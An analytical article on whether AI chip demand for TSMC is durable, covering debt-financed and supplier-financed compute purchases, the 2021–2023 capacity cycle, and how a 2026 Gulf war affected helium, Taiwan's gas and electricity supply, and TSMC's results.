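Smaller cloud companies rely much more on borrowed money than Amazon or Microsoft do. In October 2026, a post on X about the debts of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, set off a fall in AI shares. *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Samsung and the memory maker SK hynix lost more than 8%, and that TSMC fell 2% on the day of its third-quarter results. Some chip shares recovered part of their losses after Nvidia's Jensen Huang said CoreWeave's cost of capital was decreasing.

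The fall shows that investors see debt as a weak point, but it doesn't show that CoreWeave can't pay. Jensen Huang's reassurance also deserves some caution because Nvidia supplies CoreWeave and owns shares in it. In September 2025, Nvidia also agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth US$6.3 billion.

Debt is likely to matter more over time. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than US$5 trillion over five years. It said about half of the money was expected to come from outside the companies' own cash flow, mostly as debt. Lenders can quickly stop lending if interest rates rise or a borrower fails, even while AI use is growing. 박 reports that worries about higher interest rates contributed to October's fall in Asian chip shares.

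Suppliers also finance some of the purchases. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy US$30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said it would invest up to US$10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to US$5 billion. These investments could therefore pay for up to half of the purchase. Sceptics call such deals circular because they can raise a supplier's sales without any new money from the people who use AI.

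This deal was too small to explain Nvidia's growth. Its US$10 billion is less than a tenth of Nvidia's sales in a single quarter of 2026, and the purchases are spread over several years. But Nvidia earned a net profit of US$65.3 billion in that quarter, so it could finance far more of its customers' purchases if demand weakened. Its sales and its orders from TSMC might then hold up for a while after demand that Nvidia wasn't financing began to fall.

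Fontanelli asked in July whether TSMC would invest in AI companies in this way, and Wei said it had not so far. TSMC's own revenue is therefore not circular, but some of the money may have come from such deals further down the supply chain.

In October Laura Chen of Citigroup asked how TSMC allowed for funding problems, power shortages and the risk of building too much. TSMC replied that its forecasts already included cloud companies' spending, finances, construction and power supply. It said demand still exceeded supply after these adjustments, and that it had seen no sign of a slowdown. TSMC did not publish the forecasts, so outsiders can't check how large the adjustments were.

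### The plan of 2021 and the fall in 2023

TSMC has expected lasting demand during a shortage before. In April 2021, people working and studying at home were buying computers, and carmakers had to stop production lines for lack of chips. TSMC announced it would invest US$100 billion over three years. It said 5G phone networks and high-performance computing would support growth for years, much as it now says AI will.

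TSMC's revenue rose by about a third in 2022. Phone and PC makers then found they had too many chips and cut their orders while they used them up. Revenue fell 8.7% in 2023, to US$69.3 billion. In New Taiwan dollars, revenue fell 4.5%, but net profit fell 17.5% because factory costs did not fall with sales.

The fall came about two years after TSMC announced the plan, roughly the time it takes to build a factory. Chip companies often decide to expand when chips are scarce, but the shortage may be over by the time the new capacity arrives.

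TSMC kept investing. In October 2022 it cut that year's planned spending from at least US$40 billion to about US$36 billion. Judging by the figures it gave in January 2026, it spent about US$96 billion over the three years, nearly all of what it had planned for the period.

The investment still paid off. Revenue rose 30% in 2024 to a record US$90.1 billion, and the factories were soon too small to meet demand. TSMC had correctly predicted long-term growth, misjudging only the path it would take. It was also lucky, because much of the later growth came from AI systems like ChatGPT, which appeared a year and a half after TSMC announced the plan.

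Most AI processors go to companies that plan their data centres years ahead, whereas much of the extra demand in 2021 came from households that bought a laptop and then didn't need another for years. But TSMC now depends much more on AI chips. In 2023, growing AI orders softened the fall in sales of phone and PC chips. If AI orders fell now, phone and PC chips would be too small a part of revenue to make up for it.

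### Whether demand will outlast the new factories

The current shortage alone is not large enough to fill the new factories. Analysts assumed in July that demand for TSMC's newest nodes was 30% to 50% above supply. If supply grew by 20% a year and demand stayed the same, the gap would close between late 2027 and late 2028. Much of the new capacity will arrive after that, so demand would have to grow to fill it.

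TSMC expects that demand to come, but Wei is unsure whether growth will be steady. When Hariharan asked in January whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row, he said, "I do not know." In July he said demand would be very strong until 2029 or 2030, but that he was not sure whether there would be a dip before then.

Orders could dip in 2028 without contradicting his forecast, and that would hurt TSMC because the costs of its new factories would be rising at the same time. The timing of demand therefore matters to investors almost as much as whether it lasts.

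Several observations could help to distinguish a lasting rise from an overbuild:

| Observation | Lasting rise | Overbuild |
|---|---|---|
| Rental prices for older AI processors | Fall slowly as better models appear | Fall sharply, with many processors idle |
| Stocks of processors at designers and cloud companies | Grow in line with sales | Grow much faster than sales |
| Income from AI services | Catches up with the cost of the chips | Stays behind as depreciation rises |
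| Money for new purchases | Comes mostly from the buyers' own earnings | Comes increasingly from debt and suppliers |
| AI developers' commitments | Developers pay on time and sign new contracts | Developers delay or renegotiate payments |
| TSMC's building plans | Machines arrive on schedule | Finished buildings wait for machines although suppliers can deliver |

If demand for AI chips weakens, the price of renting them will probably fall first. A company can stop renting processors within weeks or months, but TSMC's revenue would fall only after its customers had used up their stocks and cut their orders. In late 2026 the prices Anthropic paid for short-term computing suggested a shortage, while the worries about CoreWeave showed that some of the funding for the boom could disappear quickly.

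## Whether AI demand withstood the Middle East war

TSMC's third-quarter revenue was 41% higher than a year earlier, which is better evidence of whether AI demand withstood the war than its first-quarter results. Fighting began only a month before the first quarter ended, and TSMC had started making the chips it sold that quarter well before the war. TSMC also kept its factories supplied with electricity and helium, although Taiwan's state energy companies absorbed part of the extra cost. The war was still going on in late 2026, and Taiwan still could not rely on gas from Qatar.

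### The war and TSMC's calendar

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea, and tanker traffic soon fell almost to zero. Before the war, one-fifth of the world's trade in oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG, gas cooled to a liquid for shipping) passed through the strait, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Discuss Peace Deal, Restarting Shipping* (2026).

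| Date in 2026 | War | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | – | Forecasts first-quarter revenue |
| 28 February | US and Israeli attack on Iran | – |
| 4 March | Iran declares the strait closed | – |
| 31 March | – | First quarter ends |
| 8 April | Ceasefire | – |
| 16 April | – | First-quarter results and new forecasts |
| 17 June | Interim accord to reopen the strait | – |
| 8 July | Truce breaks down | – |
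| 16 July | – | Second-quarter results, larger capital budget |
| 15 October | – | Third-quarter results |

The war was under way for 32 of the first quarter's 90 days. Brent crude, the main international oil price, passed US$100 a barrel on 8 March and later peaked at US$115 to US$126, depending on the measure. Asian gas buyers lost most of their supply from Qatar, one of the largest LNG producers. Helium also became scarce and expensive, because Qatar extracts about a third of the world's supply from its natural gas and ships it through the same strait as its LNG.

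The war could hurt TSMC by interrupting its supplies, raising its costs or making its customers spend less. An interruption would reduce shipments at once, and higher costs would narrow the margin. Weaker spending would reduce new orders long before it reduced revenue. Only weaker spending would reflect a change in AI demand, so a quarter without power cuts or shortages is little evidence that customers still want as many chips.

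### Helium and other materials

Chipmakers use helium mainly to control temperature. In etching, a machine removes material from the wafer with electrically charged gas, which heats the wafer. Helium flows through the narrow gap between the wafer and its holder and carries the heat away. It works well because it conducts heat very well and doesn't react with anything. Chipmakers also use helium to find leaks in vacuum equipment, since its tiny atoms escape through very small holes.

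Helium is hard to stockpile. Suppliers ship it as a liquid at about −269°C, and it slowly warms and boils off, so a container usually keeps it for only about six weeks. A factory can store some as compressed gas and recycle part of what it uses, but it still needs regular deliveries in a long war.

On the April call, Huang said that TSMC buys specialty chemicals and gases, including helium and hydrogen, from several suppliers in different regions and had safety stocks. He therefore expected no "near-term impact on our operations from material supply", according to LSEG. He did not say how many weeks the stocks would last or how much of TSMC's helium normally came from Qatar, so outsiders could not judge from his statement how secure supply was for the rest of the year.

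TSMC's later output is better evidence. It sold far more advanced chips in the third quarter than in the first, and its managers named shortages of clean rooms, packaging, testing machines, memory and substrate film, but not of helium. Prewar helium stocks could hardly have lasted until September, so TSMC must have found enough elsewhere, probably some of it in the United States, the largest producer. It may have paid considerably more for this helium.

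### Taiwan's gas and electricity

Electricity was the more serious risk, because TSMC can't buy it from another region. Taiwan generated a little over 40% of its power from natural gas in 2024, and nearly half after it closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. It imports almost all of that gas as LNG, about a third of it from Qatar before the war. Qatari gas therefore supplied roughly 15% of Taiwan's electricity.

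Taiwan can store little gas, and the law requires importers to hold only about 11 days' worth. If only the third of deliveries that comes from Qatar stopped, that stock would cover the gap for about 33 days. A tanker takes roughly two weeks to sail from Qatar to Taiwan, so the last cargoes to leave before the strait closed would have arrived in mid-March. Without replacements, Taiwan would have run short around 20 April, just after TSMC's earnings call.

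Chip factories run day and night, and even a brief power cut can ruin the wafers being processed and force engineers to clean and recalibrate equipment. A gas shortage would not necessarily have led to power cuts at TSMC, since Taiwan could have burned more coal or asked other users to save electricity first. But TSMC uses about a tenth of the island's electricity, which makes it hard to protect completely in a severe shortage.

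In April Huang said that the government had announced "sufficient LNG supply through at least May" and was looking for more gas from other regions and preparing backup plans, so he concluded that TSMC would see no near-term disruption. The announcement meant that the government had arranged enough shipments, not that the gas was already in Taiwan.

The government's assurance on gas supply also ended a month before the end of TSMC's revenue forecast, which ran through 30 June. A wafer started on the day of the call would not be finished until 6 August if it needed 16 weeks. TSMC was therefore relying on the government to find more gas. That was reasonable to expect of a rich country with seven weeks' experience of the crisis, but it was not guaranteed.

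Taiwan did find fuel to last beyond May, the last month that the April announcement covered. Domestic supply remained stable in late July, according to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*. But the fighting had spread to the Red Sea, and on 27 July the government brought forward its planning for winter oil and gas supplies. In June the state oil and gas company, CPC, had expected Qatari shipments to resume from early September, according to Liu (2026), in *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*. That depended on the strait reopening, and the truce broke down on 8 July.

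### Why first-quarter revenue was a poor test

TSMC's customers made most of the decisions behind its first-quarter revenue before the war. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated in 2021 that making a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks on an advanced process, and that packaging and testing can add up to six more. Consistent with this, TSMC held inventory equal to 80 days of production costs at the end of March, much of it presumably unfinished wafers.

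The table shows production timelines for two AI processors that each need 16 weeks in the wafer factory and four in packaging. TSMC starts one in November. It starts the other on 2 March, the first Monday of the war and the day the customer orders it.

| | Started before the war | Ordered after the war began |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC starts the wafer | 3 November 2025 | 2 March 2026 |
| The wafer is finished | 23 February 2026 | 22 June 2026 |
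| TSMC ships the packaged processor | 23 March 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
| Revenue appears in | First quarter | Third quarter |

TSMC ships the processor ordered in November more than three weeks into the war, at least four months after the order. The processor ordered in March brings in no revenue until the third quarter, even if TSMC starts making it immediately. TSMC's advanced production lines were full, so a new order would probably have waited. A simpler chip that needed only 12 weeks and no advanced packaging would still not have left the factory until 25 May.

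Ordinary orders placed after the war began therefore could not have added to first-quarter revenue. The war could still have reduced it, because customers can postpone deliveries or refuse to pay for wafers already in production. They evidently did not do this on a large scale. TSMC sold more in March, the quarter's only full month of war, than in January or February, and first-quarter revenue slightly exceeded the range TSMC had forecast six weeks before the attack. These results are good evidence that the war did not stop production or deliveries in its first month, but weak evidence about new orders.

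The second quarter is also a weak test of demand. With 20 weeks between starting a wafer and shipping the chip, every AI processor that TSMC delivered before 18 July came from a wafer started before the war. The third quarter was the first in which most chips came from wafers started during the war, but customers had designed those chips and reserved much of the capacity long before. In July Wei said it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production.

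### The April forecasts and the order queue

TSMC's forecasts of 16 April were better evidence of demand than its first-quarter revenue, because management made them after 47 days of war, when customers had had time to react. TSMC still expected second-quarter revenue to be about 10% higher than in the first, and it raised its outlook for the year. It would have had little reason to do either if many customers had been cancelling or postponing orders.

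The capital budget is evidence about longer-term demand, because most of the new capacity will serve customers in 2028 and later. TSMC moved its planned spending toward the top of its range. If it had feared a long fall in demand, it would at least have stayed in the middle to keep its options open. When Haas Liu of Bank of America asked what had changed since January, Wei answered that AI demand was very strong and that TSMC was trying to "pull in all the equipment" it could. Part of the increase may therefore have been for machines that TSMC had already planned to buy and now wanted sooner. The change was also small, so it only modestly supports the claim that demand was holding up.

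TSMC had more orders than it could fill, which weakens both forecasts. Suppose a foundry can make 100,000 wafers a month and has 300,000 waiting in its queue. Customers order 130,000 a month, so the queue grows. Then a war frightens them, and new orders fall by almost 40%, to 80,000 a month. The foundry still makes and sells 100,000 wafers a month by working through the queue, which shrinks by 20,000 a month, so its revenue stays at a record level for another 15 months.

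TSMC's managers would notice a change in demand much earlier than its investors, because they see new orders and cancellations every week. Outsiders can therefore learn something from a forecast or an investment decision that they can't learn from current revenue. But managers may regard a drop in orders as temporary, especially if they would rather not cancel a factory. TSMC doesn't publish the size of its order backlog, so nobody outside the company can check how new orders changed in March and April.

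### Costs after April

In April, Huang could not yet say how much profit would fall because of rising chemical and gas prices, and in July he no longer listed them among the factors for the second half (LSEG). Their effect was probably small compared with the other factors.

The war could still have raised TSMC's costs. An extra NT$10 billion spent on chemicals and gases in the second quarter would have lowered its gross margin by about 0.8 percentage points. The margin rose by 1.5 points that quarter, so savings elsewhere could have hidden a cost of this size. The later fall in the margin is not evidence of war costs, because TSMC had predicted that starting N2 production would lower it.

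Electricity costs are easier to estimate. Taipower, the state-owned utility, expected its fuel costs to rise by more than NT$120 billion in 2026 because of higher gas prices, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). If Taipower had passed all of this on to its customers in proportion to their use, TSMC's share would have been around NT$12 billion, or about 0.2% of the revenue it expects for the year. Expensive gas could therefore badly hurt Taiwan's households and smaller manufacturers while barely changing TSMC's profit.

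The state also shielded electricity and gas users from part of the increase. For September, CPC raised gas prices by 5.83% for electricity producers but left them unchanged for households and industry, according to Focus Taiwan's *Natural gas prices to consumers, industry to remain unchanged* (2026). The government also proposed a record supplementary budget of NT$607.6 billion, with nearly 70% for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*.

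In October business groups supported state subsidies for Taipower and CPC, while some scholars objected that taxpayers should not have to fund them (Focus Taiwan's *Business groups back Taipower, CPC subsidies; scholars dissent* (2026)). The scholars have a point about TSMC, which keeps half its revenue as net profit and could easily pay the full price for energy. Because of the subsidies, TSMC's accounts slightly understate what the war cost, but by the estimate above, its margin would have been almost the same without them.

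### Customer spending during the war

A war in the Gulf could reduce spending on AI chips by making energy and borrowing more expensive or by causing a recession. Energy prices probably had a limited effect, because most large AI data centres are in the United States, which produces more gas than it uses. Phone and PC buyers were more exposed, because households that pay more for fuel have less to spend on a new device.

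The cloud companies' large spending plans for 2026 are poor evidence that AI demand withstood the war, because the companies announced most of them in late January and early February, before it began. Wei's statement in July that these companies continued to give TSMC a "very strong signal and positive outlook" doesn't add much either, since he had used the same phrase in April.

TSMC's own decisions in July are more convincing evidence. On 16 July, eight days after the truce broke down, it raised its capital budget and announced the additional investment in Arizona. Huang, who in April had forecast "significantly higher" spending over the next three years, now said it would be "even more significantly higher". TSMC must have prepared these decisions during the truce, but it could have delayed the announcement if the renewed fighting had changed its view of demand. By then it also had four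 and a half months of wartime orders to judge from.

Purchases further down the supply chain also held up. Nvidia's revenue kept growing through October, although some of those sales will have come from its own backlog. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts for computing power are less likely to reflect old orders, because companies sign them shortly before they need the capacity. Most of the contracts that raised Anthropic's third-quarter costs probably date from after February.

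By the autumn there was good evidence that the war had not pushed AI demand below what TSMC could supply. It is impossible to tell whether demand would have been even higher without the war, because TSMC could not have sold many more advanced chips anyway. In July, however, Wei gave both component prices and "macroeconomics uncertainties" as reasons for weak demand for phones and other price-sensitive products. The war probably contributed to that weakness, but memory prices were rising before it began, and TSMC's figures can't separate the two effects.

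### The conflict and Taiwan's energy supply in late 2026

The war had not ended by early December. In July The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump considered the ceasefire over, although talks continued. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts between February and August, each of which only paused the fighting temporarily. On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer saw a need for an agreement with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026).

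Oil was still getting out, as US forces escorted tankers through the strait and pipelines carried some of the oil around it (Associated Press, *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast*, 2026). Some owners sent their tankers through at night with tracking systems switched off and transferred the oil to other ships in the Gulf of Oman. Gulf oil exports in November were still above 80% of their pre-war level (Pan, *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*, 2026). The price of oil was about 30% higher than before the war (Ship & Bunker, *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist*, 2026), but well below its peak.

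These arrangements could fail quickly. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said several tankers had struck mines in the strait at the start of December. Analysts thought the workarounds were too expensive to last, and 26 seafarers had died since the war began, according to Naharnet's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (2026).

Gas shipments had recovered much less than oil shipments, and gas matters more to TSMC. Qatar's exports were still severely disrupted in October (Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026)). LNG needs refrigerated tankers, which are expensive and much harder to replace than oil tankers, and Qatar has no pipeline to carry its gas to a port outside the strait. The state company QatarEnergy studied pipelines and rejected them, partly because an enemy could attack them too. It has started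 buying American LNG on long-term contracts to profit from high prices if the strait closes again (MarineLink's *QatarEnergy Purchases Long-Term LNG Supplies In Case of Future Hormuz Disruptions* (2026)). Bousso (2026), in *Middle East LNG industry remains hostage of Iran war*, expected Gulf LNG shipments to remain heavily curtailed until there is a durable settlement.

CPC's hope of regular Qatari deliveries from September was therefore probably too optimistic. Taiwan had replaced the missing gas for more than half a year, but it was competing with other Asian and European buyers for the remaining supply. A cold northern winter would make gas harder to secure. Taiwan's small reserves also left it little time to react if another supplier failed.

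Taiwan nevertheless plans to rely on gas for much of its future electricity. In October the economics ministry announced 25 more gas-fired units totalling 26 gigawatts, more than half of the island's current peak demand. *Taiwan plans 25 gas-fired units to secure power for 10 years* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the ministry wants them for chip factories and AI data centres. The new plants should prevent a shortage of generating capacity, but they will need imported gas. Unless Taiwan builds more storage and buys less of its gas from the Gulf, TSMC's growth will make the island more vulnerable to the next closure of the strait.
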